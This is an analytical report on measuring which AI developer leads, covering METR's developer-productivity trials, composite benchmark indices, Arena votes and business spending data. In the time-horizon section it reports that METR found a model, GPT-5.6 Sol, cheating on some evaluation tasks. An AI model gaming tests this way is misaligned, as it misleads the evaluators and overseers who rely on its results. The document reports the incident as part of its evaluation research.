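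Two studies varied the names of competing models, but they used AI models as the judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to medical questions and favoured answers from their own model by about 1.24 places even when the names were hidden. Showing the names reduced this bias by only 0.09 places, so the preference must have come mostly from the answers themselves. Neither result is strong evidence of how people react to the same names, but they show that hiding names isn't always enough to remove favouritism, and that a label's effect in one experiment may not appear in another.

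### What programmers felt and what the clock showed

Programmers can misjudge their tools even after hours of using them on work they know well. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, showed this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. The tools in the trial are long out of date, so it matters here only as evidence about people's judgment.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 experienced programmers as they completed 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or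 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Their records showed that tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so their estimate was well outside it. Experts were even further off. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%.

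The programmers' overall impression conflicted with the times they had recorded themselves for each task. Someone who had kept no records would have had only the impression.

Sixteen people working on mature projects don't represent all programming. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and Becker and colleagues stressed that the result didn't mean AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would be no better. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five had contributed. But the gap between how fast people felt they worked and the times they recorded would be just as worrying if AI had made them 10% faster and they had believed it was 50%.

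Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that people's enthusiasm for AI had spoiled the experiment. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

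One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, but the experiment would show no benefit if the programmer left out the tenth task.

In the data METR did collect, the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the original programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much. Some people were also running several agents at once and working on something else while they waited, so they could no longer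 say how long a single task had taken.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and founders. The median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question (METR, 2026). The median answer for speed was higher, at three times. METR distinguishes value from speed because AI can speed up tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate chart that a project doesn't need.

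METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four possible reasons: its staff know about the earlier gap and may have corrected for it; they may have overcorrected; AI may help less with their work; or they may find it harder to switch to work that AI does well. METR leans weakly towards the first. If either of the first two is right, people's reports about their own productivity depend partly on what they have read, and a group that reads optimistic forum posts could overstate its gains.

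The largest claims look the least reliable. Seven people in METR's survey said on at least two questions that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. The sample also has problems, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. Managers seem to see smaller effects. LeadDev reports that only 26% of the engineering leaders it surveyed had seen a real gain, while GitHub says that 88% of Copilot's users feel more productive. The leaders may have missed some benefits, because only 31% of organisations were measuring the impact.

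### When errors cancel

METR's trial compared working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't show that programmers are wrong about which tool is best. If they overestimate every tool by the same amount, they can be badly wrong about the benefit and still rank the tools correctly.

Suppose a programmer's rating of tool A is the sum of its true benefit, an error that applies to all AI tools and an error that applies only to A. When the programmer compares A with B, the shared error disappears:

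rating of A − rating of B = (benefit of A − benefit of B) + (A's own error − B's own error)

For example, tool A might save 10% of a programmer's time and tool B 15%. If people overestimate both by 40 percentage points, roughly the error in METR's trial, they will believe that A saves 50% and B saves 55%. B is still five points ahead. But if A's fashionable name adds another ten points, people will believe that A saves 60% and rank it above B.

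An error shared by two tools' ratings doesn't always cancel when the ratings are compared. Satisfaction can't exceed 100%, so general enthusiasm for AI can push both tools to 90% or more and hide a large difference between them. The error also cancels only if similar people rate both tools. In METR's survey, people who used Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains than others. Those agents may be better, but they may also attract people who are more skilled with AI or more excited about it, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

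Some errors are likely to favour particular tools. An agent that works in the background may seem faster than one that makes the programmer wait, even if it finishes later. Programmers may also be more patient with a tool they chose than with one their employer imposed. Both effects could have helped Claude Code against Copilot in early 2026, which is a reason to discount part of its 46% to 9% lead as the tool people loved most. They are less convincing explanations for a gap between Claude Code and Codex, because both are agents and were fairly new to most programmers.

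The best evidence therefore comes from people who regularly use both tools on similar work. There are many of them, since 81% of respondents to a 2026 survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel used several models, although founders and AI engineers were the largest groups in that sample. A survey could ask these people which tool they turn to when another has failed, and on what kind of task. The tools' names would still influence their answers, but because the same people would be judging both tools, a more enthusiastic group of users would not be mistaken for a better tool.

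A more informative experiment could give programmers the same harness every day, change the model at random without telling them, and record both their opinions and how long their work took. Arena's coding sessions already assign models at random and hide their names, so they are better evidence about models than a survey of the same number of people, though surveys are better evidence about which products programmers have adopted. The results from mid-2026 are strong evidence that Anthropic had the leading coding tool, but only moderate evidence that it had the most capable model for coding, and almost no evidence about who led in other kinds of work.

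## How closely do votes agree with benchmark results?

Votes and benchmarks rank models of very different ages in much the same order. The rankings match far less closely for models of similar strength, which are the ones people compare when they ask which AI developer is ahead.

### How composite indices combine tests

One benchmark covers too little to settle who leads overall, so evaluators combine many. The research group Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which treats models like students who took different exams. It assumes that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

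expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The curve has the same shape as the one Arena uses for votes, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

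Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Suppose a new model scores 59% on WeirdML, which alone would suggest an ECI of 150, and 48% on ARC-AGI, which alone would suggest 145. Its estimated ECI will fall between the two. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end is weak evidence of the model's capability.

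Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the inputs to the ECI, which range from school mathematics to freelance work but do not include votes. Epoch AI leaves out Elo-style results because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. So if the ECI and Arena agree, it is not because the ECI includes Arena's votes.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is simpler. Every model takes the same nine tests, and the index is a weighted average of the results. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 15% of the weight to AA-Briefcase, a set of long business projects. Part of the AA-Briefcase score comes from AI judges that act somewhat like voters, comparing two models' work for depth of analysis and presentation. A gain of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase adds 0.75 points to the index, so better presentation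 can raise a benchmark result too.

The choice of tests can also decide which developer ranks first. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Willison relayed its score of 61 on the index, level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice, dropping GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had saturated, and adding harder agentic tasks. These changes erased Anthropic's lead within weeks. On the revised index, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, with Sol six points behind. Astra did well on the new tests, scoring 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, against 52.0% for Fable 5.1.

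The index has since changed again. Fable 5.2's score of 65 in November therefore doesn't mean that it gained 12 points on Fable 5.1.

### What a time horizon measures

METR measures capability in hours of human work. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

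This unit is easier to interpret than index points, but METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its expanded set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Rival models with true horizons of 10 and 40 hours would both fall within that range.

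Scoring rules can matter even more than the number of tasks. In June METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Time horizons are useful for tracking progress over years, but they can't currently show which of two leading developers is ahead.

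### How well the two orders match

Benchmarks disagree with one another, so it is unreasonable to expect votes to match them perfectly. Epoch AI measured the disagreement with rank correlations, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Among 15 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks that go into it, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96.

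Combining tests also helps to predict time horizons. The ECI grew out of the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). In reading notes on the paper, chrisg777 records that single benchmarks generally predicted METR's horizons less well than the combined score did. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79. A few did better than the combined score, but they had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so luck could explain their better results.

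Across 33 models released between January 2025 and June 2026, the rank correlation between the ECI in Epoch AI's August 2026 data and Arena's vote-based text ranking of November 22 is 0.80. Where Arena lists a model at several settings, this comparison uses the closest match, or the highest place if there is no clear match.

That is slightly higher than the correlation between two typical benchmarks. It is lower than the 0.90 correlation between the ECI and a typical benchmark, but that figure is inflated because those benchmarks are part of the index. On this evidence, Arena's text votes are about as informative about general capability as one ordinary benchmark. The 33 models aren't a random sample, and many recent models are missing, so the second decimal place means little.

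The disagreements follow a pattern. These are some of the largest, with each model's place among the 33:

| Model | AI developer | Place by ECI | Place by votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 5 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 8 | 16 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 12 (tied) | 24 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 22 | 12 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 24 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 33 | 23 |

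Nine of OpenAI's ten models in the sample place lower with voters than on the ECI. The exception, GPT-4.1, is the only one of the ten that does not reason at length before it answers. On average, Anthropic's models place nearly three positions higher with voters than on the ECI, and Google's place about three higher. Someone who judged developers by Arena's text ranking would therefore have rated OpenAI lower than someone who used benchmarks.

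### Why agreement fades among similar models

Two measures can correlate strongly across many models but weakly among the leaders, because almost any measure will rank the better models higher when they differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own figures, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and any sensible test would rank the newer model higher.

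Statisticians call the effect range restriction. If r is the correlation across all models and u is the spread of ability in a smaller group as a fraction of the full spread, the correlation in the smaller group is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose r is 0.9 and the leading models have a fifth of the full spread, so u is 0.2. The top of the fraction is 0.18 and the bottom is √(0.19 + 0.0324), or about 0.47, which makes r′ about 0.38. The correlation is lower because the leading models differ less in ability, while the influences that affect only one measure, such as voters' taste or a quirk of one test, are as large as before.

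If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.9 means that they put about 86% of pairs of models in the same order. With a correlation of 0.38, they agree on only about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The comparison between Arena and the ECI shows the same decline. The last column of the table below gives the result of applying the formula to the correlation of 0.80, using each group's standard deviation of ECI scores.

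| Group | Models | ECI range | Actual correlation | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33 | 137.5–161.0 | 0.80 | |
| Highest ECI scores | 11 | 149.6–161.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Crowded middle | 12 | 144.2–147.1 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Strictly, the formula applies to ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, and with 12 models the figure of 0.16 could easily have been 0 or 0.4. Still, the match is close. It also shows that agreement weakens because models' scores are close together, not because the models are near the top. Votes ordered the 11 best models fairly well, and those covered a wide range, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. But votes were hardly any guide to the order of the 12 models in the middle, which were within three ECI points of one another.

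The ECI itself is unreliable when the difference between scores is this small. In August, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with 90% intervals of roughly 158 to 170 for both. When two models are that close, a disagreement between votes and the index doesn't mean the votes are wrong.

### The leading models in November 2026

The table below compares votes with other results for three Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. Brackets show the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. An empty cell means there is no comparable result.

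| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text score | 1,503 ±9 (max) | 1,506 ±6 (high) | 1,503 ±3 (high) | below the top 15 |
| Arena agent ranking, net improvement | 27.4% | 19.1% | | |
| Arena Coding Index | 1,487 (max) | 1,380 (max), 1,315 (high) | below the top 15 | 1,279 (max) |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% (high) | about 21% | | about 21% |
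| FrontierMath Tier 4 | | | | 97.6% |

The text and agent scores are from IT之家's weekly tables. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. The November results are from the launch post *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) by Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome.

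The three Claude models are level in text votes, but Fable 5.2 succeeds on 41% of freelance projects and Opus 5.5 on 21%. Both results can be right, because a test separates models best when they fail about half of its tasks. Under the ECI formula, if the tasks were easy enough for Opus 5.5 to succeed on 97.5% of them, the same difference in ability would put Fable 5.2 at 99%. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 1.5, and few voters would see a prompt on which only one of the two models failed.

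Arena's cost figures suggest that ordinary chat is an easy test for models. The median text prompt cost $0.24 with Fable 5.2, while the median task in the coding sessions cost $33.11 and took an hour (Arena). Measured by cost, the model did nearly 140 times as much work on the coding task, so it had far more opportunity to do better or worse than a rival.

Effort settings are weaker evidence that chat is the easier test. In the text ranking, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored only seven points higher at high effort than at their default setting, enough to change one vote in a hundred. In the coding sessions, Opus 5.5 gained 65 points by going from high to max, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 85. These gains are not directly comparable because the two scales are different. Comparing places is no more reliable, because scores in the text ranking are very close together. Seven points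 moved Opus 4.6 from 13th place to seventh in that ranking, while 65 points moved Opus 5.5 only from fifth to second in the coding sessions.

Effort settings also affect how large the lead of Anthropic's newest model appears. In the Coding Index, Fable 5.2 at max is 172 points ahead of Opus 5.5 at high but only 107 ahead of Opus 5.5 at max, so more than a third of the first gap comes from the setting. Effort is less likely to explain Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index, where Anthropic ran it at high, which is below its maximum.

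Even in the coding sessions, users' confirmations of completed tasks barely separate the models. Sonnet 5.5 came first on this signal with 1,346, followed by Fable 5.2 with 1,338 and Opus 5.5 with 1,334, all at max. Fable 5.2's large overall lead must come from the other signals. Most users probably set tasks that all three models can finish, as they do in chat, whereas every model still fails most of the freelance projects.

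OpenAI's models are absent from the top of the text ranking even though they were entered. Arena's log shows that GPT-6 Astra joined on September 11, at max effort, and that the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on September 25. Astra's place outside the top 15 therefore means that it scored no more than 1,493, the score of the model in 15th place. Voters would choose Gemini 4 Carbon over it at least 55% of the time.

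The same inference doesn't work for OpenAI's newer models. Arena's log up to October 26 has no text entry for GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2, although GPT-6.2 Astra was sixth in the Coding Index in November. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index when OpenAI released it. A reader who concluded that OpenAI had fallen behind because none of its models was near the top of the text ranking could have been judging the company by a model it had already replaced.

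Astra's results vary widely. It has a modest score in text votes and matches Opus 5.5 on freelance projects. In September, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. Ordinary chat contains very little mathematics of that difficulty, so votes could not have revealed this strength.

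### Faults in the tests

FrontierMath also shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated about 14 months after introducing it, within the one to three years it finds benchmarks usually take to saturate. If the next two models both score 98%, the test can't show which is better at math, even if one can solve much harder problems.

Votes on easy prompts are saturated too, but this is harder to notice than on a benchmark, where readers can see the models' scores bunched near 100%. An arena still ranks the models, because people pick winners even when both answers are good.

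Benchmark scores can also be inflated when a developer's training data contain the questions and answers, because the model can remember solutions that it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's questions and has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of all the questions. It will get the memorised tenth right and half of the rest, for a score of 55%. The extra five points would be enough to change the leader on many tests. Evaluators respond by keeping questions secret. In September, partly to prevent gaming, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45% of its index, but public tests still made up more than half. Arena is less exposed to this problem because its visitors keep writing new prompts, though some prompts repeat.

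Developers choose which results to publish, so they can mislead readers with accurate numbers. Google's launch table for Gemini 3 showed the model ahead of its rivals on 19 benchmarks. That table probably reflected a real lead, but such tables are weaker evidence than they look. If two equally capable models take 40 tests, each will win about 20 by luck, and either developer could then publish an accurate table of 19 wins. Independent indices avoid this problem by fixing the list of tests before the results are known.

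The software around the model can matter more than any of this. ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at max effort with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps, Astra scored 99.9% at high effort, a lower setting, and cost less to run. This 37-point difference is almost twice the gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index.

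The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the 99.9% score and describes the test as saturated. This fairly describes what Astra can do with suitable software. But comparing that score with a rival's score from the standard harness would be unfair, since the rival might gain as much from better software.

None of these measures has natural units either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets six questions out of ten right isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. By the same reasoning, scoring 41% to Opus 5.5's 21% doesn't make Fable 5.2 twice as capable. The essay compares the ECI to IQ, whose equal steps come from how statisticians build the scale. Votes have a slight advantage here because a win rate has a plain meaning, though it measures how often people prefer a model rather than how capable the model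 is.

### Beyond general capability

A single number works as well as it does because models that are good at one kind of test are usually good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI to see what such a number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of the remaining variation.

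The first component captured about half the variation. All of its main weights were positive and of similar size, so it amounts to a measure of general capability. The second captured much less, and gave positive weights to agentic tests, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values on this second component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

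The evidence for this second component is weaker than its name suggests. It was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with random data, and the researchers had to estimate many missing scores. But it fits what people were saying about Anthropic's priorities at the time. Epoch cautiously infers that no single underlying ability governs everything, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

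Developers have different strengths, but a profile based on models from 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to what those strengths are now. The older division had begun to blur by September, when Astra beat Fable 5.1 on two kinds of agentic work, command-line tasks and automating business software, while Fable 5.1 did better on long business projects and scientific programming. The November results resemble the older division at first glance, with Fable 5.2 ahead on freelance projects and Astra strong in mathematics.

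### Where a disagreement comes from

The most useful evidence comes from comparisons that change one factor and hold the rest constant. If a newer model does much better on hard tasks but barely better in chat, the most likely cause is the questions visitors ask. Those questions, rather than poor judgment by voters, explain most of the tie between Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's lower places in the votes probably have a different cause. If easy prompts had been hiding its models' strength, they should have risen in the ranking based only on expert prompts. In LMArena's data from December 2025, they fell slightly while Anthropic's rose. Voters seem to like something about Anthropic's answers that the correction for length and formatting doesn't remove. The tests may also contribute to the gap, because the ECI includes many mathematics and coding problems, where long reasoning helps most.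 The available data can't separate these two explanations, so forecasters should not treat either list as correct for OpenAI.

Other gaps come from the tests themselves. Astra received two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, and its five-point deficit to Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index disappeared when the tests changed. Neither gap can reflect a difference in capability. A claim that one developer leads by a few points on a composite index should hold under different weights before anyone relies on it.

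When a model leads on several tests of one kind but not on tests of another, the best explanation is that models have different strengths. Fable 5.2's lead in long, practical work comes close to meeting this standard, since it appears in the Remote Labor Index, the Intelligence Index and Arena's agent sessions, which three organisations produced by different methods. OpenAI's research results and FrontierMath both support Astra's strength in mathematics, but FrontierMath is saturated, so it can't show that Astra is stronger than Fable 5.2.

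Some disagreements between votes and benchmarks are too small to explain. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon was slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon, and Neon also had a higher preliminary score in Arena's coding sessions. Arena's text voters preferred Carbon by 15 rating points, which corresponds to winning 52 votes in 100. Arena ran Neon at a higher effort setting than Carbon, so even this comparison of two models from the same developer reflects a difference in settings as well as in the models.

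## What do spending and usage show about who leads?

In the latest payment records, more American businesses pay Anthropic than pay OpenAI, but about five times as many American consumers pay OpenAI as pay Anthropic. Both figures count paying customers rather than stated opinions, yet they point to different leaders. Buyers care about price, convenience and familiarity as well as capability, and businesses and consumers weigh these differently.

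### What a purchase adds to a vote

Unlike a voter on Arena, a buyer bears the consequences of a bad choice, uses the model repeatedly and can cancel. Repeated use is most helpful for revealing rare faults. Suppose a model makes a serious hidden mistake on one task in 20. Someone who reads one answer has a 5% chance of encountering such a mistake, while someone who gives the model 60 tasks in a month has a 95% chance of encountering at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

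Buyers who choose the wrong product still have to notice the mistake, and long use doesn't guarantee that they will judge it well. In METR's trial, programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed. A purchase is also evidence only that somebody found the product worth its price, and in a company that person may never have used it.

### The latest figures

The best-known business figures come from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Its AI Index gives the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports the October results. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examines consumers' credit and debit card payments. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that app makers use to send requests to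 hundreds of models. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts code on GitHub that carries an AI tool's mark. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share their work. The revenue figure is from Anthropic's amended securities filing, which Fortune (2026) summarised in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
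| US businesses paying each developer | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% |
| US consumers paying each developer | April 2026 | OpenAI 2.4%, Anthropic 0.5% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter | 2025 | Anthropic, Google and xAI each led for a time |
| Revenue | July–September 2026 | Anthropic $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier |
| Marked code on public GitHub | Up to November 2, 2026 | Claude Code 83% |

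Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 US businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). A business counts once for each developer it pays, whether it buys one subscription or a thousand. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the index excludes employees' use of free tools such as Gemini and AI features inside other software, and that it doesn't measure how heavily a business uses what it buys.

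Spending data also can't show which developer a business prefers if the business pays both. In spring 2026, 52% of the businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). In April, 34.4% of all businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. These figures imply that about 23% paid both, 12% paid only Anthropic and 9% or 10% paid only OpenAI. Anthropic's two-point lead came entirely from businesses that paid only one of them.

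Comparing developers by revenue instead of customer numbers gives most of the weight to a few businesses. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. The median business in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI in October, compared with $16.32 for the median business overall. The biggest spenders are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so revenue largely reflects the needs of a small and fairly uniform group.

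Revenue also depends on price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by late summer. At the lower price, a developer would have to sell 69% more tokens to earn the same amount. Total revenue is also hard to compare across companies because their businesses differ. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's, according to estimates cited by Egan and colleagues.

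The consumer study leaves out free users and accounts that employers pay for. Its main sample contains 82 million of the 174 million people in the records, because the researchers kept only months with at least 20 transactions, to make it likelier that they were seeing someone's main card (Nordqvist, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, 2026). PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) later estimated that 4.5% of US consumers pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, compared with 2.9% who paid any of four developers in the card study. The gap could reflect growth since April or a difference in method. OpenAI's lead in consumer revenue is probably smaller than its lead in customers, because The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) reports that Claude's subscribers spend far more per person.

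OpenRouter measures the volume of text, which favours models that write at length. If two models each complete 100 jobs and one uses three times as many tokens, it will have 75% of the volume. Its customers are mostly young companies that make apps, nearly half of its recent traffic was programming, and its data don't cover what people do in ChatGPT. Automated agents could distort volume even more if they ran day and night without anyone judging their work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found little sign of this among Ramp's customers. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as its share of ordinary card purchases. Businesses' token use still seems to follow people's working hours.

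Several of these sources have a financial interest in the AI market. Ramp sells tools for controlling AI spending and a router that directs requests to different models, so it benefits when businesses worry about AI costs and shop around. SaaStr runs a venture fund. Of the four researchers who studied OpenRouter, two work at Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, and one has a post at Amazon, which has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. One of the researchers behind the consumer study is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the card data. These interests are a better reason to doubt the sources' forecasts than their counts. For example, Ramp's warnings about the cost of the most expensive models could help sell its products, but it would gain little from putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

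### Marked code on public GitHub

Claude Code's 83% share is the most lopsided result in the table, but it is also the least suitable for comparing tools. The gap was much smaller in JetBrains' summer survey, where 39% of programmers used Claude Code at work and 16% used Codex.

Programmers save changes as "commits" and propose adding a batch of them to a project through a "pull request". Amplifying counts 214.1 million commits and pull requests that carry a coding tool's mark, but the tools mark their work differently. Claude Code signs commits by default. Codex's total includes only pull requests that its cloud service opened, because work done with its command-line tool appears under the programmer's own name. Replit's agent saves a commit after every prompt. Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026, so most of its earlier work is missing from the count.

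Which tool leads can depend on whether commits or pull requests are counted. Codex has opened 5.1 million pull requests in total, and Claude Code has opened 4.2 million. Claude Code has 42.5 marked commits for every pull request it opened, while Copilot has 2.2. At Copilot's rate, Codex would have about 11 million commits. At Claude Code's rate, it would have 217 million, more than Claude Code's own 177 million. Nobody knows which rate would be right for Codex. Claude Code led in pull requests in the latest week, with 1.6 million marked to Codex's 318,000, but that count is broader and includes pull requests showing signs of AI help.

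Public counts also miss private projects, where companies do most of their paid work. Copilot has 4.7 million paid users, yet its agent's public pull requests fell from about 45,000 a week in December 2025 to 12,000 in late October 2026. Amplifying can identify those pull requests exactly, so the fall is real, but the public count doesn't show whether companies' private use fell too.

Acceptance of the code doesn't prove its quality either. Of 268 merged pull requests in the more substantial projects that Amplifying sampled, 56% had no human reviewer other than the author. The counts are most useful for tracking one tool while its signing rules stay the same. They show that public use of Claude Code grew enormously in 2026, but they can't show how many times more popular it is than Codex, let alone how much better it is.

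### Why market share and capability come apart

Economists often describe a choice between two products with a curve of the same shape as the one Arena uses for votes:

P(buyer chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

V = q − p + h

Here q is how much better A's model is for the buyer's work, p is how much more it costs, and h is everything else in A's favour, all in the same units. Suppose 60% of buyers choose A, so that V is about 0.4. A may simply be better, with q at 0.4 and no other difference. But A may also be worse, with q at −0.6, and make up for it with an h of 1.0 because it comes with software that buyers already have. The 60% is the same in both cases, so market share alone can't reveal q. (The numbers are invented.)

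Price can limit the use of a company's strongest model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, and Ramp described its adoption as mediocre. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for their whole staff because these worked well enough. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a similar report in August. The same preference is visible on OpenRouter, where in December 2025 about nine tenths of the text went through models that scored roughly 0.6 or less on the Intelligence Index, while the best available model scored above 0.7.

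Spending data can understate how many businesses use Google's AI. Gemini comes with Google Workspace, a package of email and office software, at no extra charge, as Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* notes. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that only 4.5% of Ramp's businesses paid Google for AI in January, but that figure would not include a company whose staff used Gemini only through Workspace. Google had the top model on the Intelligence Index in late October, and its small share of separate purchases is no reason to doubt that result.

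A developer can also lack the computing power to serve a strong model well, and poor service can drive customers away even if the model's ability hasn't changed. The news digest *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* (2026) reports that a shortage of computing power degraded Anthropic's service in spring 2026. Conversely, Kharazian lists abundant computing power among the reasons to expect SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, to win more business.

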